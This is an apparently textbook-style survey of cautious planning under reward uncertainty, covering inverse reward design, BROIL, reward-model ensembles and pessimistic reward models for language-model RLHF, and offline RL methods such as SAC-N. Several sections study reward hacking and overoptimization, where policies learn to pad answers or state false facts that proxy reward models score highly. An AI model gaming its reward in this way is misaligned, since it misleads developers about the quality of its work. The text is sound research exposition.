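Lavaland is a gridworld, a map of square cells on which the robot moves in four directions. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass. The test maps were 66.5% dirt, 28.5% grass and 5% lava. The experiment compared the share of test runs in which the robot entered a lava cell with the share for a robot that optimized the written reward literally.

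In two simple versions, the robot had features that directly indicated the terrain. One version tested for side effects, with a lava indicator that was never active in training. The other tested for reward hacking, with two sensors whose readings matched on every cell in training. In testing, lava produced the target's reading on one sensor and grass's reading on the other. Alice's reward didn't show which sensor to rely on, since relying on either would have led to the same training behavior. The samples therefore assigned different rewards to lava, and the worst-case planner went to a target that both sensors indicated.

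In two harder versions, the robot saw no terrain indicators, only 50 numbers per cell that varied randomly around an average for the cell's type of terrain. Alice valued the target at +1, dirt at +0.1 and grass at −0.2, and forgot that lava might exist. In the raw-feature version, she fitted a linear reward to 1,000 examples of the three familiar terrains. In the classifier version, she trained a classifier to label each cell as dirt, grass or target and assigned her values to the labels.

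The worst-case planner entered lava less often than the literal robot in both simple versions, and the raw-feature results were similar. The raw-feature results are the most interesting because nobody had given the robot a concept of lava. The training terrains left some directions in the 50-dimensional space unconstrained, so weights that implicitly penalized lava were about as likely as the ones Alice wrote.

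All the methods did much worse with classifier features. The classifier had no label for lava, so there was a fair chance that it would label at least one lava cell as a target and that the literal robot would head for it. The planner had trouble for a different reason. It learned from behavior on a map that the classifier had already labeled, and the labels are a non-linear function of the 50 numbers. The inference had to find linear weights that reproduced this behavior and also estimate the uncertainty in those weights. Finding the weights was much easier with raw features, because Alice's reward was itself linear.

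These 2017 experiments were toy problems with a simulated designer. The measure favors caution, since a robot that never left its starting cell would get a perfect score. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues chose the planner by comparing the options on the two simple versions, so the results on those versions show their method at its best.

### Avoiding gold along with lava

Planning for the minimum reward keeps the robot out of lava, but it can also keep the robot away from unfamiliar things that are good, such as a pot of gold. If the training environment had no gold, the posterior for the gold weight is just the prior, as it is for lava, and one sample with a negative weight is enough to make the robot avoid gold. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge this.

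Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020) argued in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* that the right amount of caution depends on the job. A car should slow down or change lanes for a strange object in the road, but a robot vacuum has much less to fear from a strange pattern on the floor. Even a car can be too careful, for example if it never merges onto a busy highway. Their method, BROIL, lets the user set the balance:

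$$\max_\pi\;\; \lambda\,\mathbb{E}[\psi(\pi,R)] + (1-\lambda)\,\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha[\psi(\pi,R)]$$

Here $R$ is a reward drawn from the posterior, $\psi$ is the policy's performance under it, and CVaR (conditional value at risk) is the average of $\psi$ over the worst $1-\alpha$ share of the samples. With 2,000 equally likely samples and $\alpha = 0.95$, CVaR averages the worst 100. If $\alpha$ is so high that the average includes only one sample, CVaR is the trajectory-wide minimum.

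The disputed answer in the previous section has eight scores of 2 and two of −1. The worst 20% of its scores average −1, and the worst half average 0.8. It beats the other answer's constant score of 1.2 only when $\lambda$ is above 0.92 if we use the worst 20%, or above 0.67 if we use the worst half.

A more obvious way to measure the tail would be a quantile, such as the score that 95% of the samples exceed. Optimizing a quantile over uncertain rewards is NP-hard, however, and it ignores how bad the remaining 5% are. CVaR can be written as a maximum over one extra number, $\sigma$:

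$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha[X] = \max_{\sigma}\Big(\sigma - \tfrac{1}{1-\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(0,\sigma - X)\big]\Big)$$

This lets Brown and colleagues include it in the standard linear program for planning. A laptop solved the resulting program for thousands of states in a few hundred seconds. A follow-up, *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2021), uses the same formula with policy-gradient training.

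One test was about when to replace parts in an aging machine. Replacement was expensive. Doing nothing was cheap on average but carried a growing risk of a very high cost as the machine aged. With $\lambda = 1$, the policy never replaced anything. With $\lambda = 0$, it always replaced parts in the oldest of the four states and sometimes in the two before that. Intermediate values of $\lambda$ lowered expected return slightly but greatly improved results in the worst 1% of cases.

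A second test shows how much the reference point matters. The robot saw one demonstration, which crossed only white cells, and then had to plan from a corner where the shortest way out ran through red ones. Brown and colleagues compared two policies that used the same posterior and the most cautious setting, $\lambda = 0$. The policy based on absolute reward took a shortcut through a red cell, because white cells also carried high penalties in some samples and the detour was longer. The policy based on reward relative to the demonstrator's avoided red cells. The demonstrator had also crossed white cells, so the white route was no longer much of a risk.

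Brown and colleagues compared BROIL with older methods on rewards sampled from the posterior, with no true reward to check against. BROIL did better, but this shows only that it optimizes its own objective well.

### Tail planning against a known true reward

*Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), by Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues, makes that check. The researchers inferred rewards from five short demonstrations in each of 100 random gridworlds. The demonstrations covered at most 25 of the 64 cells. They estimated the posterior in three ways: with ValueWalk, a slow and accurate sampler that served as the reference; with QVIRL, their own faster method; and with AVRIL, an earlier fast method. AVRIL was badly overconfident. Its 90% intervals contained the true reward in only 52% of cells, against 89% for ValueWalk and 90% for QVIRL. For each estimate, they optimized one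 policy for mean return and another for average return over the worst 10% of cases. The table scales true return so that a random policy gets 0 and the best possible policy gets 100. Its last column gives the average return over the worst 10% of cases according to ValueWalk's posterior.

| Posterior estimate | Policy maximizes | True return | Worst 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| ValueWalk | Mean | 75.4 | 59.9 |
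| ValueWalk | Worst 10% | 75.8 | 62.1 |
| QVIRL | Mean | 70.8 | 49.0 |
| QVIRL | Worst 10% | 66.9 | 49.7 |
| AVRIL | Mean | −22.2 | −86.3 |
| AVRIL | Worst 10% | 36.7 | 14.0 |
| None (optimal policy) | True reward | 100.0 | −4.1 |

With an accurate posterior, planning for the tail made almost no difference to the true return. With QVIRL, it lowered the true return by about four points, though the standard errors are about two points each, and did not measurably improve the tail. With AVRIL, it turned a policy worse than random into a mediocre one. Planning for the tail helped most where the uncertainty estimate was worst, but it recovered only about half of what simple averaging achieved with a good estimate.

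The last row quantifies the pot-of-gold problem. The truly optimal policy appears to do very badly in the worst 10% of cases because it passes through cells that the demonstrations never covered, so a planner that optimizes for those cases will reject it. The loss bound in the previous section allows a shortfall of up to 104 points here, and the actual shortfall with ValueWalk was 24.

### Measuring regret instead of reward

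Another way to handle the reference point is to give each sampled reward its own, the value of the best plan for that reward. A plan's regret under a reward is how far it falls short of that value, and the planner minimizes the largest regret over the samples. *Optimizing Minimax Regret in Uncertain MDPs with Small Sets of Policies* (2026) uses this criterion for finite sets of decision problems that may differ in their rewards. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) applies it to language models, where an adversary may pick any reward in a region around the learned one.

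Minimizing the maximum regret solves the two-action problem. The robot can lose at most 1 point by choosing $a_1$ and at most 10 by choosing $a_2$, so it chooses $a_1$ wherever the zero is. The log normalizer that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried is roughly a smoothed version of the same idea, because it depends mostly on the best paths available under each sample.

But minimizing regret also removes much of the caution that kept the robot out of lava. Suppose an unfamiliar cell lies on a shortcut that saves 1 point, and one reward sample values the cell at +10 while another values it at −10. The shortcut is then worth 11 or −9 relative to the safe route. A planner that maximizes worst-case reward relative to the safe route takes the safe route. A planner that minimizes worst-case regret takes the shortcut, because the possible loss of 9 is smaller than the possible missed gain of 11.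 The robot avoided lava because its planner used familiar behavior as the baseline and ignored missed gains. That may well be right for lava, but the designer has to make that judgement because the posterior doesn't contain it.

### Asking the designer for more evidence

Caution sacrifices less reward if the robot can narrow the posterior. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) does this by asking the designer to choose between a few candidate rewards at a time. In the paper's example, Alice wants a program to buy flights. She adds penalties for price and number of stops until it picks the $7 nonstop flight she wants, but she forgets about overnight flights because it never wrongly picked one. Ordinary inverse reward design learns that the $7 flight was the best on offer but nothing about overnight flights. The active version offers her two rewards that ignore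 stops, one leading to a $6 overnight flight and the other to an $8 daytime flight. Her choice reveals what she thinks of flying overnight, even though she would never have bought either ticket.

With simulated answers, as few as five questions about small sets of randomly chosen rewards led to better choices in new environments than ordinary inverse reward design. Choosing the most informative questions improved the results further. But these questions can't reveal the weight of a feature absent from the training environment, such as lava.

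*Assisted Robust Reward Design* (He and Dragan, 2021) also changes the environment the designer works in. The method searches a large set of possible environments for one where the designer's answer would be most informative, and the designer then writes a reward that works there. In a simplified driving task, the current reward tended to fail in the environments the method proposed, and the car's behavior in unseen environments improved faster. If the set contains nothing like what the car later meets, the designer won't find out about a failure there until after deployment.

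*Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (Liampas, 2023) combines active queries with risk-averse planning. The robot collects environments in batches as it encounters them, asks simulated designers about each batch, and plans cautiously until its posterior over rewards narrows. It needed about 40 updates to reach optimal performance when each new batch introduced unseen features, compared with at most 30 when all the features were present from the start.

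Liampas compared the per-step minimum, using 10 or 100 samples, with an uncertainty penalty that subtracted 1 or 100 times the variance. Subtracting the variance once gave the best combination of reward and certainty. But while the posterior was still wide, the cautious planner earned much less than the one that maximized expected reward, and it caught up only when the expected-reward planner had also become optimal. Its variance was about half as large early on. Lower variance is valuable if some mistakes are catastrophic, but the experiment's true rewards included no lava-like disaster that would show this benefit.

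### When no candidate is close to the true reward

All of these methods assume that the candidate rewards include one close to the true reward. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of terrain encoded as red, green and blue values. A linear reward must then be a weighted sum of the three colors, and no such sum is likely to match what Alice wants. The methods also assume that designers make independent random errors. A designer who misjudges the same thing every time would bias the inference, and more rewards from her would only increase confidence in the wrong result.

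Mindermann and colleagues tested a case where the true reward was quadratic in the features but the inference considered only linear candidates. The posterior narrowed as usual, and the robot chose badly in new environments. It planned with the posterior mean, but taking the minimum over posterior samples would have helped little, since samples from a narrow posterior nearly agree and would all be wrong in much the same way.

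## Reward-model ensembles in training language models

Inverse reward design can draw thousands of candidate rewards from a posterior, but a developer training a language model usually has only three to five reward models, because each is a large network that must be trained and run. Coste and colleagues say they were the first to test whether so few are enough to stop overoptimization in language models.

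### Five reward models that differ only in seed

Coste and colleagues rebuilt the gold-proxy set-up of Gao and colleagues with open models. A 1.4-billion-parameter policy wrote two answers to each of 46,000 prompts, and a 7-billion-parameter gold model, trained on human preferences, scored both. They trained proxy reward models with 7 million, 44 million or 1.3 billion parameters on these pairs. Human labelers disagree on roughly a quarter of such comparisons, so they made a second version of the dataset with 25% of the labels wrong. The proxies picked the correct answer in 60–75% of held-out pairs.

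The main experiments used ensembles of five 44-million-parameter proxy reward models. Under best-of-n with up to 12,500 samples, or about 8.4 nats, the minimum and the variance penalty showed no overoptimization, and the mean showed it only with noisy labels. All three rules ended with higher gold scores than the average single reward model, by up to about 30% with clean labels and up to about 75% with noisy ones. The clean labels were a weak test of the cautious rules, since Coste and colleagues found it hard to produce any overoptimization with them in this range of n.

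Overoptimization was harder to prevent in reinforcement learning. Without a KL penalty, using the ensemble's minimum reward or penalizing variance across the ensemble reduced overoptimization but did not remove it. Adding a small KL penalty of 0.01 removed it without noticeably reducing performance. A single reward model needed a penalty of 0.2, which kept the policy so close to its starting point that its final gold score was much lower.

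Percentage gains in gold score are hard to interpret, because they depend on where the score's zero lies. Coste and colleagues also report win rates, the share of prompts on which the ensemble's answer got a higher gold score than a single reward model's answer. With noisy labels, the win rates for the smallest and largest proxies were:

| Proxy size | Optimizer | Mean | Variance penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
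| 7 million | Best-of-n | 57.7% | 61.3% |
| 7 million | Reinforcement learning | 50.8% | 59.0% |
| 1.3 billion | Best-of-n | 72.3% | 73.8% |
| 1.3 billion | Reinforcement learning | 56.2% | 63.1% |

Under best-of-n, most of the gain came from using five models instead of one, and combining their scores conservatively added little. At 44 million parameters, the mean won 57.8% of the time and the minimum 58.3%, a difference smaller than the spread between individual reward models. Conservative aggregation mattered more under reinforcement learning. With the smallest proxies, the mean of five was hardly better than a single model, while the minimum won 57.9% of the time and the variance penalty 59.0%.

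Disagreement among the ensemble members during training may explain this result. A policy trained on the members' mean score drifted towards answers that they scored differently. With clean labels, the variance of their scores nearly tripled. With noisy labels, it started much higher and grew about 2.5 times, compared with about 20% when the policy was trained with a variance penalty of 0.1.

Coste and colleagues found that these results also held with 35% of the labels wrong, and when reinforcement learning ran for 10,000 steps instead of 3,000. Ensembles of four did noticeably better than ensembles of three, but a fifth member added little. The single reward model with the highest validation loss did not lead to overoptimization, while others with lower losses did. A developer therefore can't identify a safe model by its validation loss, which is a good practical reason for using several.

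The sample answers qualify the scores, because the ensembles removed padding but not false facts. When the prompt asked for the airport closest to Seattle, the policy trained on a single reward model repeatedly called Seattle-Tacoma a "major hub" until it ran out of space. The policy trained on the ensemble's minimum gave a tidier answer but put the airport 43 miles away, and the policy trained with the variance penalty put it 70 miles east of the city, when it is about 14 miles south.

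The design also leaves out much of what makes reward models fail in practice. The labels are synthetic, so the gold model's errors count as correct. If the people who labeled its training data liked long answers and the gold model learned that preference, a policy that pads its answers would score well on both the proxy and the gold model, and the error would go undetected. Wrong labels scattered through the dataset don't reproduce this problem because they don't consistently favor one kind of answer. The gold model and the proxies are also all language models, which Gao and colleagues recognized as a weakness in their own design. The five ensemble members start from the same pretrained network and see the same data. Eisenstein and colleagues found that ensembles work better when their members come from separate pretraining runs than when they differ only in fine-tuning seed.

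### Sharing parts to save memory

Coste and colleagues' models were small even by 2023 standards. Five copies of a 44-million-parameter model take very little memory, but three copies of a 7-billion-parameter model take about 42 gigabytes at 16-bit precision, and reinforcement learning must also hold the policy in memory. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Efficient Reward Model Ensemble*, could not run three separate reward models of that size during reinforcement learning. Ensemble members can instead share most of their parameters. $M$ denotes the parameters of the language model, $L$ those of the scoring layer on top, and $A$ those of an adapter, a small set of extra parameters that adjusts a large network without changing its original ones.

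| Design | Parameters to load | Scores per answer |
|---|---|---|
| $k$ separate models | $k(M+L)$ | $k$ |
| Shared base, $k$ scoring layers | $M+kL$ | $k$ |
| Shared base, $k$ adapters and scoring layers | $M+kL+kA$ | $k$ |
| Averaged weights | $M+L$ | 1 |

For a 7-billion-parameter model, a scoring layer has a few thousand parameters, so the second design needs about as much memory and computation as a single model. Ahmed, Rafailov and colleagues (2024) tested it in *Scalable Ensembling for Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation*, using three scoring layers, or heads, and taking the lowest of their scores. The proxy and the policy each had 1.3 billion parameters, the gold model had 6.7 billion, and the prompts came from the same collection of instructions that Coste and colleagues used. Ordinary reinforcement learning overoptimized. The three-headed model did better, reaching about the same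 gold score as three separate models. It needed one pass through the data, compared with three for each separate model.

The savings come at the price of diversity. If $f(x)$ is the list of features that the shared base computes for an answer $x$, and $h_i$ holds the weights of head $i$, two heads differ by

$$r_i(x) - r_j(x) = (h_i - h_j)^\top f(x)$$

If the base gives a padded answer and a useful one nearly the same features, every head will give them nearly the same score, and no head can reject one while accepting the other. Adam Gleave and Geoffrey Irving had found in 2022 that disagreement among reward models fine-tuned from one language model was only weakly related to their errors. Ahmed and colleagues suggest that their results differ because the earlier work used summaries and theirs used open-ended instructions, but they did not test this. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*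 (2026) concludes more broadly from such studies that different seeds, or even different models, do not guarantee different errors on the answers that an optimizer reaches.

The choice of three heads is also less well supported than it seems. Ahmed and colleagues cite Coste and colleagues for the claim that a fourth or fifth member brings no gain, but Coste and colleagues saw a noticeable gap between three and four. More heads require almost no extra computation, so there was little reason to stop at three, although Ahmed and colleagues suspected that more heads would add noise rather than useful diversity.

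Adapters restore some diversity by letting each member compute slightly different features. Zhang and colleagues found that adapters alone worked badly, since the base had never learned to predict rewards. So they first trained the whole base on one set of preferences, with all the heads attached, and then trained a separate adapter and head for each member on another set. On a 7-billion-parameter policy, with best-of-n up to 200, three adapter members did as well as three separate models. Under reinforcement learning, adapters gave the best results of the designs that fit in memory. On MT-Bench, a test of multi-turn conversation, the policies scored 4.35 with adapters and 4.20 with heads alone, a gap about as large as its margin of error.

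Zhang and colleagues used the mean for these comparisons and found that subtracting a multiple of the standard deviation from it performed about the same. This isn't strong evidence against conservative aggregation, because best-of-200 sampling amounts to only 4.3 nats of optimization, about half as much as Coste and colleagues' largest search.

### Merging the members into one model

In 2024, Alexandre Ramé and colleagues proposed weight averaged reward models (WARM). The developer fine-tunes several reward models from one pretrained network under different conditions, such as different learning rates, and then averages their parameters. The resulting model takes the same amount of compute to run as any one of them.

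This approximates the mean of the members' scores when fine-tuning has moved each member only a little. If $\theta_0$ holds the pretrained parameters and $\theta_i$ those of member $i$, then

$$r(x;\theta_i) \approx r(x;\theta_0) + (\theta_i - \theta_0)^\top \nabla_\theta\, r(x;\theta_0)$$

The right-hand side is linear in $\theta_i$, so averaging the parameters gives the same result as averaging the scores. But this leaves only one score, so there is no minimum to take and no disagreement to penalize. The members must also start from the same pretrained network, because the parameters of separately pretrained networks don't correspond to one another. This rules out the kind of diversity that Eisenstein and colleagues found most useful.

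Fu and Xue (2026), in *UMM-RM*, merge at a finer level, within a single reward model. They make eight copies, called experts, of certain layers. One expert processes every piece of text, and a router sends each piece to a few of the other seven. After training the model on preferences, they merge the eight experts into one ordinary layer, giving the always-active expert a weight of 0.75 and dividing the remaining 0.25 among the others in the proportions that work best on 1,000 preference pairs.

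The merged model scored a batch of answers in 382 milliseconds, the same as an ordinary reward model, while an ensemble of four took 1,544. Training took about two hours, against one for a single model and four for the ensemble. Fu and Xue compared the merged model with WARM and with ensembles of four that used the mean, the minimum or the variance penalty. All the reward models had 1.1 billion parameters, and the comparison used AlpacaFarm's instructions as prompts and reinforcement learning with a KL penalty of 0.01. Merged models that had used four or six routed experts at a time generally reached higher gold scores than any of the other methods.

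The margins are less impressive in a head-to-head comparison of the final policies, with a small language model, GPT-4.1 nano, as the judge:

| Merged model's training | Opponent | Won | Tied | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four active experts | Mean | 11.8% | 71.1% | 17.1% |
| Four active experts | Minimum | 27.0% | 63.4% | 9.6% |
| Six active experts | Mean | 22.0% | 60.4% | 17.6% |
| Six active experts | Minimum | 28.3% | 60.2% | 11.5% |

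The four-expert model lost to the mean ensemble but easily beat the worst-case (minimum) ensemble. This is indirect evidence that the mean ensemble produced better answers than the worst-case one, whereas Coste and colleagues found the reverse under reinforcement learning.

None of these reward models predicted preferences well, though. On held-out comparisons of helpfulness, the single ordinary model picked the preferred answer 44.6% of the time, which is worse than guessing. The ensembles reached about 55% and the best merged model 57.6%. The test set had only 500 pairs, so sampling error alone is about two percentage points. The merged models' gold scores still fell after their peak. Fu and Xue also trained their gold model on the same preference data as the proxies, so any bias in those labels could have raised both the gold and proxy scores.

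### The same rules on a larger policy

In *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025), Dai, Chen and colleagues tested the worst-case rule and the variance penalty on a policy with 7 billion parameters, five times the size of Coste and colleagues'. They trained an 8-billion-parameter gold model on 57,000 comparisons from UltraFeedback, a public collection of answers by many language models. They then used the gold model to relabel 30,000 pairs for training proxy reward models with 774 million, 1.1 billion and 2.7 billion parameters. Each ensemble had four members, and they trained the policy by reinforcement learning.

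Policies trained against either kind of ensemble still overoptimized. Dai and colleagues attribute this to answers unlike the reward models' training data. The policy produces more of these answers as training goes on, and all the ensemble members may overrate them. Their own method penalizes the policy for words that would be very unlikely given the reward model's training data, and it kept the gold score rising for all three sizes of proxy reward model.

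The result may be compatible with the 2023 findings, though it appears to contradict them. Dai and colleagues list the KL penalty as a separate baseline and describe the ensembles without one, and Coste and colleagues also saw overoptimization when their ensembles ran without a KL penalty. If the missing penalty explains the result, both studies show that a worst-case ensemble alone does not stop overoptimization under reinforcement learning. Dai and colleagues' study doesn't show whether a small KL penalty would still be enough with a policy of this size.

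### Taking the minimum inside direct preference optimization

The worst-case rule can also work without a reward model, as in the method of Barla and colleagues, whose members are policies trained with DPO. Let $\pi_\ell$ be member $\ell$, and let $\zeta_\ell(x)$ be the correction that puts its rewards for a prompt on a common zero. The worst-case reward for an answer $a$ is

$$r^-(x,a) = \beta \min_\ell \left( \log\frac{\pi_\ell(a|x)}{\pi_{\text{init}}(a|x)} - \zeta_\ell(x) \right)$$

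where $\beta$ is the strength of the KL penalty. The policy that maximizes this reward minus the penalty gives each answer a probability proportional to $\pi_{\text{init}}(a|x)\,e^{r^-(x,a)/\beta}$. Substituting the reward cancels the starting model and leaves

$$\pi_{\text{out}}(a|x) \;\propto\; \min_\ell\; \pi_\ell(a|x)\, e^{-\zeta_\ell(x)}$$

An answer is therefore probable only if every member gives it a reasonable probability. Suppose one member gives three possible answers probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and another gives them 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3. Ignoring the correction, the minima are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.1, and dividing by their sum gives 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25. The first answer's probability is then 0.25, compared with 0.7 under the first member alone.

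Nobody can add up the minima over all of a language model's possible answers, but the system can sample without the sum. It draws an answer from one member and accepts it with a probability equal to the lowest probability any member gives that answer, divided by the probability the chosen member gives it. In the example, the system accepts 40% of draws from the first member, so an answer takes 2.5 draws on average. When the members agree, it accepts nearly every draw. Barla and colleagues suggest that a system which rejects too many draws in a row could reply that it doesn't know.

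Repeated draws are slow, so most of their experiments take the minimum one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. This is only an approximation to the policy in their proof, and win rates were somewhat lower than with full answers. The members were adapters on a shared model, trained on UltraFeedback. Barla and colleagues measured how often each trained policy beat its own starting model on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark of open-ended instructions with a language model as judge. They compared their method with two other cautious versions of DPO:

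| Starting model | Ensemble of policies | χ²PO | DPO with supervised fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 8 billion | 76.1% | 70.7% | 69.7% |
| Mistral, 7 billion | 87.2% | 82.8% | 72.4% |

These figures compare each method at its best point in training. A developer can't reliably avoid ordinary DPO's later decline by stopping early, because the win rate did not peak when validation loss was lowest. Barla and colleagues report that the method also performed well on a 34-billion-parameter model.

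Their two competitors assume that the developer knows roughly how the answers in the dataset were produced. That assumption fails for UltraFeedback because some of its answers come from proprietary models such as GPT-4. In a small synthetic problem where the assumption held, the gap narrowed. A practical drawback of the ensemble is that its output is a rule for combining several policies, so every member has to run to write each answer, and the developer has no single model to train further.

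### Making one reward model pessimistic

*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) penalizes uncertainty in best-of-n sampling using one reward model instead of an ensemble. It ranks answers by $\hat r(x,y) - \lambda\,\alpha(x,y)$, where $\hat r$ is the reward model's score and $\alpha$ is a separate estimate of how uncertain that score is.

Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, put the pessimism into the reward model itself. Their method, PET, starts from an ordinary reward model and fine-tunes it to minimize

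$$\big(V_r(\pi_r) - V_r(\pi_{\text{ref}})\big) + \beta\, \mathcal{L}_D(r)$$

Here $\pi_r$ is the best-of-n policy that chooses answers using the reward model $r$, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a fixed reference policy. $V_r$ is the average score that $r$ gives a policy's answers, and $\mathcal{L}_D(r)$ measures how badly $r$ predicts the human choices. At each step, the system draws several answers to a prompt and finds the one the current reward model scores highest. It then adjusts the reward model to lower that answer's score relative to the reference, as long as this doesn't make the model fit the data much worse. A larger $\beta$ gives the fit more weight and makes the reward model less pessimistic.

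Suppose the human comparisons are equally consistent with scoring some strange answer 3 or −1. With ordinary training, the score depends on how the network happens to extrapolate, and five networks with different seeds may all extrapolate to 3. PET pushes the score towards −1, since that fits the comparisons equally well. It searches for a lower score directly, whereas an ensemble relies on different seeds to produce one.

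PET has some disadvantages compared with an ensemble. An ensemble can reject one answer because of member 1 and another because of member 4, while PET has to find one function that scores both answers low. PET also lowers the scores only of answers that appear among the n samples during fine-tuning, so a policy that later searches further could find other overrated answers.

Xu and colleagues tested a pessimistic reward model on TL;DR, a dataset of Reddit posts to summarize. Best-of-n with the pessimistic model beat human-written summaries 39.2% of the time, compared with 32.0% for the ordinary model. They also ran reinforcement learning with no KL penalty. The policy moved far from its starting point but still did as well as or better than DPO and two cautious variants of DPO. On IMDB film reviews, where the true reward is known, the pessimistic method did significantly better than the other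 methods. Both tasks are narrower than the open-ended instructions in the ensemble studies.

PET still has to fit the human labels. If the labelers preferred longer summaries, PET can lower the scores of summaries far longer than any they saw, because the labels don't constrain those scores. For summaries of ordinary length, it has to keep the preference for the longer one, even if that summary isn't better.

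## Pessimism in offline reinforcement learning

Offline reinforcement learning trains a policy on a fixed log of past behavior, such as hospital records or recordings of people driving, without letting it try anything out during training. This makes it attractive where experiments would be dangerous. But the policy can learn to take actions the log doesn't cover, where its learned scores may be far too high, and nothing in training will correct them. Methods similar to the minimum and the uncertainty penalty that Coste and colleagues used on reward models appeared in this field a few years earlier.

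Each entry in the log records a state $s$, an action $a$, a reward $r$ and the next state $s'$. A neural network uses these entries to learn a value function $Q(s,a)$, which estimates the total reward from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting well afterwards. A discount factor $\gamma$, slightly below 1, makes later rewards count for less.

### How the value backup spreads an overestimate

The network learns by repeatedly moving its estimate for each logged action towards a target:

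$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')$$

Researchers call this a backup because it carries the value of the next state back to the current one. The maximum causes trouble because it covers every action available in $s'$, including actions that do not appear in the log.

Suppose two actions are available in $s'$. The first appears in the log and is worth 1, which the network estimates correctly. The second never appears in the log and is worth 0, but the network estimates it at 3. With no immediate reward and $\gamma = 0.9$, the action that leads to $s'$ should be worth 0.9, but the backup gives it 2.7. The action before that gets 2.43 instead of 0.81. These values are wrong even if both earlier actions appear in the log many times. A system that could act in the environment would try the second action, receive nothing and lower its estimate.

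Errors that average zero can still cause overestimation. Suppose two actions are both worth 0, and each estimate is equally likely to be 1 too high or 1 too low. The higher of the two estimates is then 0.5 on average. If every backup adds another 0.5, the overestimate builds up to 4.5 with $\gamma = 0.9$, and to 49.5 with $\gamma = 0.99$. If two networks with independent errors score each action, and the backup uses the lower score for each, the average error of the maximum falls from 0.5 to −0.125. Algorithms for ordinary reinforcement learning had used this trick since 2018.

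A robot arm has infinitely many possible actions, so no algorithm can compare them all. Instead, a policy network proposes $a'$, and training pushes it towards actions with high estimated values. This can favour actions whose values are overestimated, much as training a language model against a reward model can favour responses that the reward model scores too highly.

The damage can be severe. In *Uncertainty-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Diversified Q-Ensemble*, An, Moon and colleagues (2021) tested soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard algorithm with two value networks, on logs from D4RL, an offline benchmark collection. D4RL scales scores so that a random policy gets 0 and an expert gets 100. Over 18 tasks with simulated walking and running robots, SAC averaged 16.2, while a policy that copied the logged actions averaged 49.9.

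### Choosing by a lower confidence bound

A pessimistic rule lowers each estimate by an amount that is larger the less information the data contain about it. *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?* (Jin, Yang and Wang, 2020) analyzes what this achieves, starting with one-step decisions.

Suppose a log covers 21 treatments, and individual results for each treatment have a standard deviation of 1. One treatment has a true benefit of 0.5, and doctors tried it 400 times. The other 20 do nothing, and doctors tried each of them once. The highest of those 20 results averages 1.87, so a rule that picks the treatment with the highest average in the log picks the useful one less than once in a thousand times. Subtracting three standard errors from each average lowers the useful treatment's score by 0.15 and each of the others by 3. The rule then picks the useful treatment more than 99% of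 the time.

Estimates may be right on average, but the same data determine both their errors and which option is chosen. The choice favors options with little data because their estimates vary most. Jin and colleagues call this problem spurious correlation.

Let $\mu(a)$ be the true value of an action, $\hat\mu(a)$ its estimate and $\Gamma(a)$ a number at least as large as the error of the estimate. If $\hat a$ is the action with the highest $\hat\mu(a) - \Gamma(a)$, and $a^*$ is the truly best action, then

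$$\mu(\hat a) \ge \hat\mu(\hat a) - \Gamma(\hat a) \ge \hat\mu(a^*) - \Gamma(a^*) \ge \mu(a^*) - 2\,\Gamma(a^*)$$

This is the same argument as for the lower-bound condition, with $\hat\mu(a) - \Gamma(a)$ in place of the lowest score. The loss is at most $2\,\Gamma(a^*)$, however uncertain the other actions are.

For a task with $H$ steps, the algorithm starts at the last step and works backwards, subtracting $\Gamma_h$ from the estimated backup at each step $h$. If $\Gamma_h$ bounds the backup error for every state and action, the learned policy $\hat\pi$ and the best policy $\pi^*$ satisfy

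$$V^{\pi^*} - V^{\hat\pi} \;\le\; 2\sum_{h=1}^{H} \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}\big[\Gamma_h(s_h,a_h)\big]$$

where $V$ is a policy's expected total reward and the expectation runs over the states and actions that the best policy would visit.

In the simplest case, $\Gamma$ is proportional to $1/\sqrt{N+1}$, where $N$ is the number of times the log contains that action in that state. If the best policy takes five steps and the log contains each of them 99 times, every $\Gamma$ is a tenth of the constant of proportionality, and the loss is at most that constant. Logging each step 399 times halves the bound, apart from slow growth in the constant. Ten thousand more entries about other routes would not lower the bound. Earlier theory mostly required the log to cover every state and action reasonably well, which real logs seldom do.

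Jin and colleagues also proved that, when rewards and transitions are linear in known features, no method can beat theirs by more than factors that depend on the number of features and steps. The loss is therefore largely unavoidable when the log does not cover the best policy's path. Two conditions of the result matter for reward models. First, $\Gamma$ must bound the error everywhere. Nobody has a formula that ensures this for neural networks, so developers use disagreement between ensemble members as a substitute. Second, the logged rewards and transitions must come from the task the policy will face.

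### The minimum over many value networks

An and colleagues extended the two-network trick to $N$ networks and called the result SAC-N. For each entry in the log, training goes through four steps:

1. The current policy proposes an action $a'$ for the next state.
2. All $N$ networks score $a'$, and the lowest score goes into the target $y = r + \gamma \min_j Q_j(s',a')$.
3. Every network moves its estimate for the logged action towards $y$.
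4. The policy moves towards actions whose lowest score among the $N$ is high.

(SAC also rewards the policy for keeping some randomness, and slowly updated copies of the networks compute the target.)

Step 3 brings the networks' estimates closer together for logged actions but not for unseen ones, so taking the minimum lowers the estimates for unseen actions more. An and colleagues confirmed this by measuring the gap between the mean and the minimum during training. The gap was much larger for random actions than for logged ones, and this difference grew with $N$.

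For normally distributed scores, the minimum lies on average 0.56 standard deviations below the mean with two networks, 2.25 with 50 and 3.04 with 500. An and colleagues chose the number of networks, and so the strength of the penalty, separately for different tasks.

| Method | Average, 18 tasks | One hopping task |
|---|---|---|
| Copying the log | 49.9 | 54.1 |
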